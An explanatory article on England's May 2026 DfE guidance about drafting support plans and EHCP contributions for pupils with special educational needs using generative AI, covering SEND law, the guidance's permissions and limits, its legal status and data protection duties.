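# Using AI to draft support plans for pupils with special educational needs: England's May 2026 guidance for schools

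## What are support plans and EHCPs, and who writes them?

A support plan is a school's own record of what a pupil with special educational needs finds hard, what help the school will give, and what the pupil should be able to do as a result. In England, teachers write these plans with the school's special educational needs coordinator (SENCO) and revise them through the year. In May 2026, England's Department for Education (DfE) updated a set of training materials called *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (the guidance). The guidance allows school staff to use AI to write the first draft of a support plan, but advises them against leaving statutory documents or key decisions about a pupil to AI.

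The main statutory document is the education, health and care plan (EHCP). The local authority (the council) issues it and is legally bound by it. Schools do not write EHCPs, but they send the authority a report on the pupil, called an EHCP contribution here, when it prepares or reviews one. The support plan, the EHCP and the contribution all describe the same child, often in the same phrases, so they are easy to confuse.

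| Document | Who writes it | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Support plan | The pupil's teacher and the SENCO, with the parents and the pupil | Statutory guidance, from which a school may depart if it can explain why |
| EHCP contribution | The school (doctors, psychologists and social workers send their own advice) | A legal duty to answer the authority, within six weeks for a new assessment |
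| EHCP | The local authority | An Act of Parliament, with a right of appeal to a tribunal |

### Who counts as having SEND

The rules come from the Children and Families Act 2014 and the *Special educational needs and disability code of practice* (2015) (the Code), which is the statutory guidance on how to apply the Act. The Code uses "must" for duties that already exist in legislation or case law, and "should" for guidance that schools and councils have to consider and need to be able to explain any departure from.

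A child has special educational needs (SEN) if a learning difficulty or disability means they need special educational provision, which is help additional to or different from what mainstream schools generally offer pupils of the same age. Having a learning difficulty means finding it significantly harder to learn than most children of the same age, or having a disability that hinders the use of ordinary school facilities. The wider term SEND also covers pupils who are disabled under the Equality Act 2010. Epilepsy or asthma can count as a disability even if the child needs no special teaching.

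Neither definition depends on a diagnosis. Under the Code, the purpose of identifying a need is to work out what the school should do, "not to fit a pupil into a category".

### From first concern to support plan

Owen, an invented pupil, is seven. In the autumn his teacher notices that he carries out only the first half of spoken instructions and that his reading has barely improved since the summer. She should first respond with teaching in the ordinary classroom that targets these difficulties. If he still falls behind, she and the SENCO assess whether he has SEN.

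Every mainstream state school must have a qualified teacher as its SENCO. The SENCO runs the school's SEN policy from day to day, coordinates help for individual pupils, advises colleagues, deals with outside specialists and makes sure records are up to date. Owen's class teacher is still responsible for his progress, including when a teaching assistant takes him out for group work.

The first document is a short note of a conversation between the teacher, the SENCO, Owen and his parents. They discuss what he does well, what he finds difficult, what worries his parents and what everyone hopes to see. The note goes on his school record, and his parents get a copy. Once the school decides that Owen has SEN, it must formally tell his parents that it is making special provision for him. He is now on SEN support, the help a school gives from its own resources to a pupil without an EHCP.

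SEN support runs in a four-step cycle, which teachers know as the graduated approach:

- **Assess.** The teacher and the SENCO analyse Owen's needs from classroom evidence, his past progress, his parents' account and his own, plus any specialist's advice.
- **Plan.** They agree the help with Owen and his parents, along with the effect they expect it to have and a date for checking.
- **Do.** The teacher carries the plan out, and the SENCO helps with problems.
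- **Review.** On the agreed date they judge whether the help worked, and change it if it did not.

Each round should use what was learned in the last one. For some kinds of need, a pupil's response to help is the most reliable evidence of what the need is, so a first plan is partly a guess to be corrected at the review.

The support plan records the second step. Contact, a charity for families with disabled children, advises parents in *Extra help at school* that a plan should cover the child's strengths and needs, the support, the intended outcomes and the review date. Owen's plan fits on a page. He will join a language group of four pupils for twenty minutes, three times a week. His teacher will give instructions one step at a time, with picture cards. By Easter he should be able to follow a three-step instruction without help in most lessons, and the adults will meet in the last week of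 term to see whether he can.

Plans often confuse the help (provision), such as the language group, with the result (outcome), such as following the instruction. The Code gives a similar example of three hours of speech and language therapy, which is not an outcome because an outcome is what the child can do afterwards that they cannot do now.

Owen's teacher types the plan and the SENCO edits it, though another school might do it the other way round. Some schools call the plan a Pupil Support Plan, a My Plan or a One Plan, and many still use the older term individual education plan (IEP). An earlier version of the Code recommended IEPs, but The Key, an information service for school leaders, notes that the DfE now leaves the format to schools.

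### Does the law require a support plan?

The law does not require schools to write a support plan, at least not as a separate document. Schools must use their best endeavours to provide the help a pupil with SEN needs, and must tell parents they are providing it. But the SEND Code of Practice uses "should" rather than "must" for agreeing the support, recording it and giving parents the record.

Parents may be told that a plan is compulsory. *SEN Support Plan*, Hampshire County Council's web page for families, says a school "must make a SEN Support Plan" once it has identified a need, which is stronger than the Code's wording. The DfE evidently sees no such duty at present, since its press release of 23 February, *Radical expansion in rights for children with SEND* (2026), promised a "new legal requirement" for schools to write individual support plans (ISPs). The Bill that would bring in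 the reforms is unlikely to be published before early 2027, according to the DfE's SEND adviser, Christine Lenehan, in Tes' *SEND reform bill unlikely to be published until new year* (2026).

In practice a school would struggle without some written record. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, expects evidence that the school monitors and evaluates its SEN support. Parents should have at least three meetings a year, with a record of what everyone agreed. If the school or the family later asks for an EHCP, the local authority will want to see what the school has already tried.

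Parents have no way to enforce the plan. If Owen's language group stops in February because the teaching assistant has left, his parents can raise it at the next meeting or use the school's complaints procedure, but they cannot appeal to a tribunal over the plan's contents. In the same press release, the DfE said that more than a million pupils were in this position and had no "legally enforceable rights". That slightly overstates the problem, because many pupils on SEN support are also disabled in the legal sense, and the Equality Act requires schools to make reasonable adjustments for them whether or not they have an EHCP.

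### From request to EHCP

Suppose Owen has been through four rounds of the cycle. A speech and language therapist has advised the school, the help has changed twice, and he is now further behind his classmates than when the help started. His parents or the school can ask the local authority for an EHC needs assessment, the formal investigation that comes before an EHCP. Young people aged 16 to 24 can ask for themselves. In Owen's case, the SENCO writes the request with his parents' agreement and encloses his support plans and the notes of each review.

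Those enclosures matter because the authority should look for evidence that the school took "relevant and purposeful action" and that the child still did not make the expected progress. A support plan that a teacher wrote for one classroom can therefore become evidence in a legal process a year or two later. If it describes needs Owen never had, or help he never got, that mistake becomes part of the evidence.

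The authority must decide within six weeks whether to assess Owen. Councils turned down more than a quarter of requests in 2025, a larger share than the year before (Booth, 2026, *Over quarter of EHCP requests rejected last year, data shows*). If Owen's authority refuses, it must give its reasons and tell his parents that they can appeal.

If it agrees, it must collect the views of Owen's parents and reports from an educational psychologist, health staff and social care staff. The headteacher must also supply educational advice, which is the school's EHCP contribution. In Owen's school, the SENCO drafts it from his records and the head signs it off. Contributors should keep to their areas of expertise, so the school can describe how Owen copes in a noisy classroom but should leave any account of his hearing to a clinician.

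The assessment may show that the school can meet Owen's needs without an EHCP, in which case the authority must tell his parents so within 16 weeks of the request. Otherwise an officer at the authority writes a draft plan. Its format varies from place to place, but every EHCP must contain these lettered sections:

- A: the views, interests and aspirations of the child and the parents
- B, C and D: the child's special educational needs, and any related health and social care needs
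- E: the outcomes sought
- F: the special educational provision, in detail
- G, H1 and H2: health provision and social care provision
- I: the school, or type of school
- J: any personal budget, which is money for support that the family can help to direct
- K: all the advice from the assessment, as appendices

Sections A and K affect how schools write. Adults often write section A in the child's voice ("I like trains and I find assembly too loud"). If they do, the plan should make clear whether the child actually said it. Because of section K, the school's contribution stays attached to the plan even after an officer has summarised it, and Owen's parents receive it with the draft.

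They then have at least 15 days to comment and to ask for a particular school, which is why section I is blank at this stage. The final plan is due within 20 weeks of the original request, but authorities issued only 46.1% of new plans on time in 2025, according to Explore education statistics' *Education, health and care plans*, a DfE release.

Writing the EHCP is legally the authority's job. Section 37 of the Act requires the authority to have the plan prepared and then to maintain it. But the teachers' union NASUWT reports that some authorities press school staff to write the EHCP itself, and it advises SENCOs to resist. The union has an interest in its members' workload and gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how common this is. Where it does happen, the school writes the statutory plan as well as its own contribution to it.

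Once the plan is final, Owen's family can enforce it. Alex Stafford and Kate Cox, solicitors at the charity Independent Provider of Special Education Advice, explain in Tes' *SEND reform* (2026) that the authority has a clear legal duty to secure the provision in an EHCP. If the plan promises weekly speech therapy and no therapist comes, the authority is responsible, even though the therapy was to take place at school. One possible route for the family is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully.

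After considering mediation, parents can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal (Special Educational Needs and Disability) against a refusal to assess, a refusal to issue a plan, the educational provision in the plan, or the choice of school.

The authority must review the EHCP at least once a year. It can ask the school to hold the review meeting, and the school's report for that meeting is another EHCP contribution. Owen's teacher also continues to set shorter-term targets for him, as part of the school's own planning alongside the legal document.

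### How many pupils have each kind of plan

In the 2025–26 school year 538,547 pupils in England had an EHCP, 11.6% more than a year earlier, and 1,319,780 had SEN without one. These figures come from Explore education statistics' *Special educational needs in England*, which the DfE published in June 2026. The two groups make up 6.0% and 14.8% of all pupils. Put together, they mean that 71% of pupils with SEN have no EHCP, and for them the school's own plan is usually the main written account of their needs. (A larger figure also in circulation, 718,800 EHCPs, includes people up to the age of 25, many of whom are no longer at school.)

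Both groups are growing while the total number of pupils falls. The number of pupils with an EHCP has more than doubled since 2016. *More than 500k pupils in schools with EHCPs* (Lucas, 2026) notes that the latest annual rise, 11.6%, is the second of that size within a decade.

The national rates mean a lot of paperwork for a single SENCO. At average rates, a state primary school with seven classes of 30 would have about 32 pupils on SEN support and eight or nine with an EHCP. Three meetings a year for each of the 32 comes to nearly a hundred meetings, each with a record to write and probably a plan to revise.

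### What generative AI does

A school might use generative AI for this work, meaning software, such as a chatbot, that produces new text or images from a written instruction (a prompt). Developers train the language model inside a chatbot on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. The model produces its answer a fragment at a time, each one a likely continuation of the text so far. Support plans have a stock vocabulary, so the result will read like a support plan whether or not it is true of the pupil. If Owen's teacher asks for a plan for a seven-year-old with a language difficulty, the draft may state that he becomes anxious when routines change. That is plausible, and true of some children, but nobody has seen it in Owen. Many chatbots can now also read files that a teacher uploads, which gives the model facts about the pupil. It can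 still misread them or fill a gap with an invented detail that reads as fluently as the accurate ones.

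## What does the guidance allow, what does it rule out, and must schools follow it?

School staff in England may use AI to write the first draft of a support plan, as long as suitably qualified staff make the decisions in it. They may also use AI to summarise several sources, draft guides for colleagues on particular needs, and produce template letters. The DfE advises them not to let AI decide whether a pupil has special educational needs, or what help or placement the pupil should get. AI may help draft a contribution to an EHCP if a professional reviews it properly, which is less strict than the headlines suggested. Schools do not have to follow the guidance, because it is training material, but several laws still limit what they can do with AI.

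The wording comes from the guidance's Module 4, which covers practical uses and consists mainly of videos. SEND comes up in the third of the five videos transcribed in the Department for Education's *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026). A presenter reads the official text between clips of school staff describing what they do. Only the presenter's lines can really count as the DfE's advice, and even those are scripted for listeners and are looser than the text of a statutory document.

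### What staff may ask AI to draft

The permission to use AI for support plans takes up half a sentence. The presenter says AI "can help draft initial versions of support plans" in a passage about cutting paperwork for SENCOs, teaching assistants and teachers. The presenter does not explain how complete an initial version may be, or what staff should have decided before asking for one.

Once Owen's teacher and the SENCO have agreed with his parents what help he will get, the guidance clearly allows the teacher to give those decisions to a tool that her school has approved for pupil data and ask for a one-page plan in the school's usual format. A teaching assistant could probably do the same, since the passage also covers their paperwork, but qualified staff would still have to make the decisions.

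The permission to summarise can cover a lot of work. By the time Owen's school asks for an EHC needs assessment, his file might hold four rounds of reviews, a therapist's report and two years of reading scores. In one of the clips, Chris Loveday, vice principal of Barton Peveril Sixth Form, describes a system his college built for this sort of job. It takes the records from a student's previous school, picks out the important points and fills in the college's forms on access arrangements (adjustments such as extra time in exams). Before that, he says, a person had to read everything and work out what mattered.

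Much of the work of summarising a child's file is administration, but the presenter treats all of it that way. Choosing what matters takes judgement, and a reader of the summary cannot see what the software left out. If the therapist wrote that Owen's difficulties might be due to his hearing, and the summary leaves that out, his teacher may plan a year of help around the wrong problem.

Template letters are the least risky item on the list, at least for routine business such as inviting parents to a review meeting. In a later video for office and finance staff, the presenter says that a person should write and own any message involving concern, reassurance or a sensitive context, though AI may still help to structure or check it. The letter telling Owen's parents that the school has decided he has SEN would surely count as sensitive, even though a template would be convenient.

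The Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) and data protection in schools* suggests using AI as a starting point for lesson plans, quizzes, revision activities, messages to parents and timetables. The list does not include support plans, but it only gives examples, so it does not contradict Module 4, where a SENCO can find official backing for drafting plans with AI.

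### The worked example is about dyslexia in general

The presenter gives one full prompt for SENCOs' paperwork, and it is for a staff guide. The user uploads two documents, a new guide to supporting learners with reading difficulties and the school's own teaching and learning framework. The prompt then asks for:

- a single page of practical classroom strategies for supporting learners with dyslexia
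- a structure that follows a typical lesson, from the starter activity through the main teaching and independent work to the plenary (the closing discussion)
- bullet points, in language that suits staff who are new to teaching
- generic advice, with a reminder that learners differ and that staff need to know each pupil's support plan

A suitable expert should check the page. The SENCO could then use it at a staff meeting, put it in an induction pack or hand it to supply teachers.

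The example is sensible, but it is also about the easiest one available. The tool works from two documents the school already trusts, the prompt contains nothing about any pupil, and nobody's help depends on the answer. A plan for Owen would need information about him, some of it sensitive, and a mistake could affect the help he gets three times a week until Easter.

Two prompts elsewhere in the module are more specific to individual pupils. One is for a biology lesson, with the strategies that work best for each of three pupils with reading difficulties attached. In the other, a teaching assistant uploads photographs of handwritten notes on a small reading group and asks the tool to sort them by pupil, pointing out progress, difficulties and anything that needs following up. A teacher would take this kind of evidence to a review of a support plan, but the output here is an internal summary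 for the class teacher. None of the prompts in the videos is for a support plan. The presenter says the accompanying PowerPoint slides have further examples on inclusion.

The videos offer a general method for writing prompts and handling the results, called FACTS: focus the prompt, analyse the output, check it for bias, tailor it to the setting, and strengthen the prompt next time. A SENCO could apply this to a support plan, but she would have to work out for herself which facts about the pupil the tool needs and which parts of the plan to decide before she starts typing.

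### What the guidance rules out

The presenter lists five uses of generative AI that "would not be appropriate". The words "such as" introduce the list, so there may be others. In outline, staff should not use AI for:

- deciding whether a learner has a special educational need
- determining provision or placement for an individual learner
- writing or finalising statutory documents, such as EHCP contributions, without significant professional review
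- supporting a pupil's social, emotional and mental health needs, except to point them towards services that can help
- anything involving sensitive personal data without the right approvals and safeguards

The item on statutory documents does not apply if there is a significant review, and the item on personal data does not apply if approvals and safeguards are in place. The items on identifying needs and determining provision have no such exceptions, and they match the presenter's closing message never to use AI for high-stakes decisions about individual learners.

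Identifying a need is the clearest case. The SENCO could use AI to put the school's notes on Owen in order. But if she pastes in the notes and asks whether Owen has a language disorder, she is asking the tool to make a judgement that the guidance tells her to keep for herself. In this instance, a specialist ought to answer the question.

Provision is harder, because the guidance lets AI draft a support plan but not decide the provision, and a plan is largely a list of provision. Suppose Owen's teacher describes his difficulties, asks for a draft plan and gets one with a language group, picture cards and a daily check-in with an adult. The AI has proposed his provision, but it probably has not determined it if she and the SENCO go on to discuss each item with his parents and drop the check-in because he does not need it. In the video on teaching, the presenter says that AI may "support and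 inform" decisions as long as staff make them. But if they approve the draft just because it looks reasonable, the software has in effect chosen Owen's help, even though staff signed the plan. The safest order is the one in the SEND Code of Practice, where the adults agree the help first and write it down afterwards.

Targets raise a similar difficulty, because the presenter also says that AI should not predict a student's attainment or progress. That advice comes from the video on lesson planning and marking, which is not about support plans. But a target such as following a three-step instruction by Easter is partly a prediction about a particular child, and the AI tool suggesting it would have no first-hand knowledge of that child.

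The exclusion of emotional and mental health support is evidently meant to prevent pupils from confiding in a chatbot. It refers to "providing support", and the presenter's reason is that such needs require human connection. A few minutes later, the presenter warns that vulnerable learners can become attached to a chatbot. Staff could misread the exclusion as a ban on using AI to draft many support plans, because social, emotional and mental health is one of the four broad areas of need in the Code. But a SENCO who drafts a plan for an anxious pupil is not using AI to support the pupil directly, although the information in that plan may be among the most sensitive the school holds.

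### Is AI barred from writing EHCPs?

Schools Week, a newspaper for the schools sector, covered the update on 28 May 2026 in *DfE guidance suggests schools use AI to draft SEND support plans*. Kenney reported in her opening lines that leaders should not let AI "write statutory documents like education, health and care plans" (EHCPs), and the subheading had the same message about drafting them. Anyone who read only that far would have learned that AI may draft support plans but not EHCPs.

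That simplifies the text. Local authorities write EHCPs, and the guidance is for schools and colleges, so the exclusion concerns the school's contribution to an EHCP. The exclusion also has a condition, which Kenney includes later in her article. The full item on the presenter's list is "Writing or finalising statutory documents such as EHCP contributions without significant professional review."

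On a strict reading, a member of staff has to write the EHCP contribution, and AI can at most summarise the records beforehand. On a permissive reading, AI can also write a first draft, and the school goes against the guidance only if nobody qualified reviews the draft seriously before the school sends it. Owen's SENCO would either write the report herself from a summary of his file or start from a draft the tool had made from the file.

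The wording supports the permissive reading. The condition comes after both verbs, so it most naturally applies to writing as well as finalising. If the writers had wanted to stop AI from drafting contributions altogether, they could have left out the last four words.

The presenter is even clearer just before the list, saying that Individual Education Plans, EHCP contributions and decisions about interventions "must remain human-led". But the presenter then allows AI to help with the administrative side of "this work", which includes EHCP contributions. That help can include "summarising documents and generating first drafts".

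That sentence also includes Individual Education Plans, the older name for support plans. A few minutes earlier in the video, the presenter said that AI could draft support plans. The two statements are consistent only if "human-led" means that people make the decisions and control the result, not that they must write every word.

A clip that follows the list also suggests that the video is not meant to tell schools to keep AI away from EHCP work, although it is weaker evidence because it is one practitioner's opinion. In it, Peter Reeves, head of digital education and training at Abingdon House School, says that AI can be "really beneficial" with EHCPs and take away a lot of time-consuming paperwork. He wants a human in the loop, and he worries that schools will lose the conversations at annual reviews in which staff come up with ideas that none of them had beforehand.

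The strict reading still has some merit. The presenter calls drafting administrative, but that is doubtful for an EHCP contribution. The local authority asks the school for advice, and choosing the words of that advice often means making a judgement. Whether the school writes that Owen "needs" an adult beside him in lessons or "benefits from" one may affect what the authority puts in his plan and what his parents can later enforce. The contribution also stays attached to the EHCP as an appendix. A school that writes its contributions without AI for these reasons is taking more care than the guidance calls for, and nothing in the guidance discourages this.

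How much review counts as "significant" remains unclear. Support plans and EHCP contributions are both human-led, and AI may produce first drafts of both, so the extra review is the main practical difference between them in the text. The presenter does not say how long this review should take, who should do it or what it should change.

The phrase "statutory documents" would also cover an EHCP itself, if a local authority pressured a school into writing one. A SENCO who used AI to write it would need to review the draft at least as thoroughly as they would a contribution to an EHCP. The guidance does not cover council officers who draft EHCPs with AI.

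### What changed between June 2025 and May 2026

The idea of using AI for pupils' plans predates 2026. In the first version of the Department for Education's *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (Module 4, 2025), the presenter said that generative AI could assist in "generating personalised learning plans", with people keeping oversight and making the decisions. This was one sentence in a two-page script about personalised learning. The script did not define a personalised learning plan, which could be for any pupil, and did not mention EHCPs or SENCOs.

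The rest of that script mostly covered tools that pupils use themselves or that teachers use to adapt materials. These tools break a task into steps, change the reading level of a text, recognise speech or describe a scene to someone with a visual impairment. At the launch, Tes' *DfE sets out how schools can ‘safely’ use AI* (2025) led with the government's hope that AI would cut administrative work such as letters and reports and give teachers more time with pupils.

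The May 2026 script on inclusion runs to nine pages. It names support plans, individual education plans and EHCP contributions, and it includes the list of inappropriate uses, which the 2025 script on personalised learning lacked. The update therefore gave staff both clearer permission and clearer limits. The DfE had already left some room for AI in SEND paperwork a year earlier, but with much less written guidance.

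The advice on pupils' data also changed. In 2025 Miles Berry, a professor of computing education at the University of Roehampton, advised viewers against submitting "pupil-level data" to AI tools and said they should anonymise it. The 2026 transcript omits that remark, though it keeps others of his, and adds the prompt in which a teaching assistant uploads notes on a small reading group to an approved tool, to be sorted by pupil. The presenter still tells staff to be "extremely cautious" with information about individual learners and to consult the school's data protection officer before using AI with anything related to SEND. But a school that took Berry's advice literally would find it close to impossible to draft support plans with AI, because a plan consists entirely of pupil-level data.

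### Who made the materials, and from what evidence

The Chiltern Learning Trust, which runs a group of schools, and the Chartered College of Teaching, the profession's membership body, developed the guidance with DfE funding. Christian Turton, the trust's lead for education technology, was the lead developer. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Safe and effective use of AI in education*, staff who work through the materials can take a free, optional multiple-choice test and earn credits towards Chartered Status, a professional award.

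According to Kenney, the developers based the 2026 update on a survey of more than 500 teachers, more than 20 new interviews with practitioners, and new research articles and case studies. She does not report the survey questions. A survey of that size can give a fair idea of what teachers want and what worries them, but not of whether AI drafts make support plans better or worse. Most of the people interviewed already use AI and like it. Two of the contributors to the inclusion video work for the trust that made it. In Module 4, the presenter cites only one study of time savings, and it is about lesson planning.

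The recommendation to draft support plans with AI rests on professional opinion, and a school should not assume that anyone has tested it on plans. The advice may still be right. Much of it is common sense about children with SEND, and the interviewees include people who run SEND provision and know the paperwork well.

Schools and colleges had downloaded the guidance more than 44,000 times when Kenney wrote. Her article appeared nine days after the update, so nearly all of those downloads must have been of the 2025 version, which had only one sentence on learning plans. A single trust could also account for many of the downloads.

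### Must schools follow it?

Schools do not have to follow the guidance. The Department for Education's *Use cases of generative AI in education* (2025), the official page for Module 4, describes "free support materials" that apply to England. The department's *Using AI in education settings* (2025) says schools can adapt the materials to suit their own needs, though it asks everyone to use Module 3, the safety module, whatever their experience. The SEND network Whole School SEND calls the update a "practical starting point", which seems about right. A school can forbid AI for support plans without breaking any rule, and nothing in the guidance itself requires a school to open the materials.

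Schools can set their own rules on AI if they meet the legal requirements on data protection, child safety and intellectual property, according to *AI in schools and colleges* (2025) on The Education Hub, the DfE's blog. The teacher and the school are responsible for anything AI produces. For most staff, the school's own AI policy is therefore the rule that matters from day to day. A teacher who drafts Owen's plan in a chatbot that her school has banned may be in trouble with her employer, even if the DfE would have been content with the plan.

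According to the disclaimer on the Module 4 page, staff "should always follow" the DfE's AI policy paper and product safety standards, and should align any use of AI with *Keeping children safe in education*, the statutory safeguarding guidance.

The Department for Education (DfE) sets out its position in the policy paper *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023), which it last updated in August 2025, nine months before the new SEND material. According to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*, the department asks schools in this paper to assess the benefits and risks of any use of AI in their own setting. The law firm Geldards, in *What schools and colleges need to know about generative AI*, advises schools to introduce AI in a way that complies with their existing legal and safeguarding duties. The DfE paper does not replace any of those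 duties.

The Department for Education's product safety standards, *Generative AI* (2025), are for companies that develop and supply AI products, though schools "may also find them helpful" when choosing one. The disclaimer tells teachers always to follow these standards, which is slightly odd because teachers cannot meet them themselves. A SENCO, for example, cannot test how a chatbot filters harmful content. In practice, following the standards means someone at the school or trust asks the supplier whether a product meets them, and staff then use only products on the approved list.

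| Document | Who it is for | What force it has in a school |
|---|---|---|
| The guidance (four modules and a leadership toolkit) | School and college staff and leaders | Voluntary training material |
| AI policy paper | Schools and colleges | The DfE's stated position |
| Product safety standards | Developers and suppliers of AI products | A help in choosing products |
| *Keeping children safe in education* | Schools and colleges | Statutory guidance, which schools must have regard to |
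| Data protection, SEND and equality law | Schools, among others | Binding |

Schools' binding duties apply whether or not they use AI. UK data protection law covers anything staff enter into an AI tool about a pupil, and gives extra protection to information about health or disability. Schools must still meet their duties to pupils with SEN, their parents and the local authority, and make reasonable adjustments for disabled pupils. Copyright law applies to any published assessments and teaching programmes that staff upload with a pupil's file.

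These duties fall on the school whatever produced the first draft. If an AI draft leaves out an adjustment that Owen needs and nobody notices, the school is responsible for failing to provide it. If the headteacher signs a contribution that describes a difficulty Owen has never had, that description is still part of the school's advice to the authority. The guidance might matter indirectly in a dispute, though this would not amount to a legal duty to follow it. Parents who complained about a careless AI draft could point out that the DfE had told staff to check it, and a school that had followed the guidance could answer them better than one that had not.

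Scotland has its own approach because education is devolved. Under the Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools*, local authorities are legally responsible for personal data when they use AI in education, and must complete a data protection impact assessment where the risk to individuals is high. In England that responsibility usually falls on the school or academy trust, so a small primary may have to make decisions that a council would make in Scotland.

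Some people in the sector would like firmer rules. In September, the Commons education committee heard that school leaders were struggling to respond to the rapid growth of AI, according to Tes' *Schools 'desperate' for clearer AI guidance* (2026). Later that month the committee's chair, Helen Hayes, told Tes that schools "urgently need" a framework (*Helen Hayes*, 2026). These complaints were about AI in schools generally, but support plans illustrate the problem well. A SENCO looking for a rule finds one permissive phrase, a list with conditions, and a disclaimer that refers her to three other documents.

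The DfE has begun work on more definite standards. In August it awarded a consultancy a £300,000 contract to develop national standards for how teachers should use AI and other technology (Tes, *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks*, 2026). In November it set out safety proposals for education technology, including SEND platforms (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026). The safety proposals could affect which products schools buy for writing plans, but the standards for teachers are more likely to cover how to use them.

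Ministers' comments on AI have sometimes been more cautious than the training videos. Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported on 17 November that Paul Waugh took that view when answering a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots" and their potential harm. Taken literally, his answer would contradict materials that his own department paid for and updated six months earlier. He was probably talking about pupils using chatbots rather than a SENCO drafting a plan, but a headteacher who saw only the headline might understandably tell staff to stop.

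## What may staff tell an AI tool about a pupil, and must families be told?

Staff may give an AI tool information about a pupil with SEND only if the school has approved the tool for that kind of information. This applies even if staff remove the child's name, because the details that make a plan useful usually still identify the child. Schools must tell families in general terms that AI tools handle pupils' data. They do not have to say that AI drafted a particular plan, though the DfE advises staff to acknowledge it.

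Support plans are a hard case for data protection because a useful draft needs details about the child. Owen's teacher has to tell the tool that his reading has stalled, what the therapist found, and perhaps what his parents said about home. All of these details go to a software company.

### Which information has extra protection?

The main law is the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which works alongside the Data Protection Act 2018. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the regulator. Personal data means information about a living person who can be identified. It includes Owen's name and address, as well as his reading scores, attendance and a note about his behaviour.

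The law gives extra protection to special category data, which includes data about health, ethnic origin and religious belief but does not explicitly include special educational needs. The Department for Education's *What data protection means for schools* calls it "best practice" to treat data about pupils with SEND as special category data too. SWGfL, an online safety charity, gives similar advice about information on special educational needs, but accepts that it may fall outside the category on a strict reading. The presenter of the guidance is less exact, and calls all such information "particularly sensitive data under UK GDPR".

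In practice the distinction rarely helps a school, because so much of a SEND file concerns health. Information about a disability can be special category data where it reveals something about a person's health, according to the ICO's *What is special category data?*. A description that leaves out the diagnosis may also count if a reader can infer the condition from it. The ICO used to consider how certain the inference was, but its guidance no longer focuses on this, according to an October 2024 note in its *Special category data*.

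| In Owen's file | How the law treats it |
|---|---|
| Reading scores, attendance | Personal data |
| The fact that he is on SEN support | Personal data, which the DfE advises schools to treat as special category data |
| The therapist's report, a hearing test | Special category data, because it concerns his health |
| A general guide to language difficulties | Not personal data, as it is not about any pupil |

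A support plan usually mixes information from the first three rows on one page, so it is sensible to treat the whole plan as special category data rather than sort it line by line.

### What must the school have in place?

The school, or the academy trust that runs it, is normally the data controller, which means it decides why and how to use the data and is legally responsible for that use. A company that handles the data only on the school's instructions is a processor, and UK GDPR requires a written contract between the two. Owen's teacher acts for the school when she uses its approved tool. If she uses a chatbot account she opened at home, the school probably has no contract with the company, but it is still responsible for what its employee did with Owen's records.

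The controller needs a lawful basis from Article 6 of UK GDPR to use personal data, and for special category data it also needs a condition from Article 9. Schools mostly rely on "public task" rather than consent. Public task means that they need the data to do a job the law gives them. The Department for Education's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA)*, a compliance checklist for schools, confirms that this will usually remain the most appropriate basis for their statutory functions. The 2025 Act added a basis for purposes such as safeguarding and emergencies, but public authorities cannot use it for their statutory functions.

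A school would probably rely on "substantial public interest" as its Article 9 condition. The Department for Education's *Privacy information* combines this condition with public task for the department's own use of pupils' data in funding. A school also needs a more specific ground. The Data Protection Act has 23, according to the ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?*, and the one for carrying out statutory functions looks the most likely fit. Most of these grounds require an appropriate policy document, which is a short written account of how the school protects the data and how long it keeps it.

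A school does not normally need parents' permission to use an approved AI tool on a plan. It must still show that the use is necessary and proportionate, and that it uses no more data than the task needs. The language group and picture cards belong in a prompt for Owen's plan, but his parents' separation probably does not, even if that is in the same file.

The school should work through these questions in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written assessment of the risks of a use of personal data, made before it starts. The law requires one where the risk to people is likely to be high. Feeding children's health details into a fairly new technology would be hard to describe as low risk, and the DfE's checklist names AI tools among the uses that may need a DPIA. In the guidance's safety module, the Department for Education goes further than the law, and tells staff to keep personal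 data out of AI tools until a full assessment has taken place and the data protection officer has advised that it is safe. (The data protection officer is the person who advises the school on this law and monitors whether it complies.)

A DPIA for support plans would describe what information staff will enter, why they need it, and whether they could manage with less. It would then list the risks and what the school will do about them. For example, the supplier might keep prompts for longer than the school expects, or a false statement about a child might be added to the child's record. One assessment can cover a set of similar uses, so the school needs one for drafting plans with a given tool, not one for each of its 32 pupils on SEN support.

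Small schools may struggle to complete even one AI assessment. The law firm Browne Jacobson reports that most schools start theirs from scratch, using general guidance that does not deal with children's data, and it wants the DfE to publish standard templates. The suggestion is more credible because templates would presumably reduce demand for the firm's own advice to schools.

### Approved tools and free accounts

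The guidance tells staff to be "extremely cautious" and to consult the data protection officer. It also says they may give a tool SEND information only if the school has approved the tool and the tool does not learn from what they upload. Taken literally, the advice to consult would mean that a SENCO contacts the officer before every plan. A standing approval makes more sense, as long as it states which tool staff may use, for which task and with what information.

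The presenter often calls an approved tool an "enterprise tool", meaning an AI tool supplied under an organisation's contract, with controls on storage and no training on what staff enter. A teacher with a free account accepts the company's standard terms on her own, and the company may be able to use her prompts to train later models. The school cannot see what she entered or delete it when she leaves.

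The same chatbot may come in both versions, with almost identical screens, so which account a teacher uses matters more than the brand. A teacher on a school laptop can still be signed in to her own account. A paid personal subscription is not an enterprise tool, because the school is not a party to the contract.

In Module 4, the Department for Education tells schools to find out whether the supplier trains on the data, where it processes the data and whether it stores it. A supplier that promises not to train on the data could still keep every prompt for months. On its page about generative AI and data protection, the department also warns that some tools collect the school's location and the user's IP address and browser details, and that other companies may be able to view or buy this information.

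Approval can also go out of date. Suppliers are adding AI to products that schools already own, so the software in which a SENCO has written plans for years may one day offer to draft them. An earlier DPIA would not cover the new function. In March 2026 the Department for Education deleted a section on "open and closed" generative AI from *Data protection in schools*, its manual for school staff, so school policies that rely on those labels need reviewing.

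If Owen's teacher has already pasted his notes into a free chatbot, she may have caused a data breach and should tell the data protection officer promptly. Under UK GDPR, the school must report a breach to the ICO within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

Separately, Owen owns the copyright in his own writing. If the teacher attaches a page from his exercise book as evidence, the school must not let the supplier train a model on it without permission. Because Owen is seven, that permission must come from his parents.

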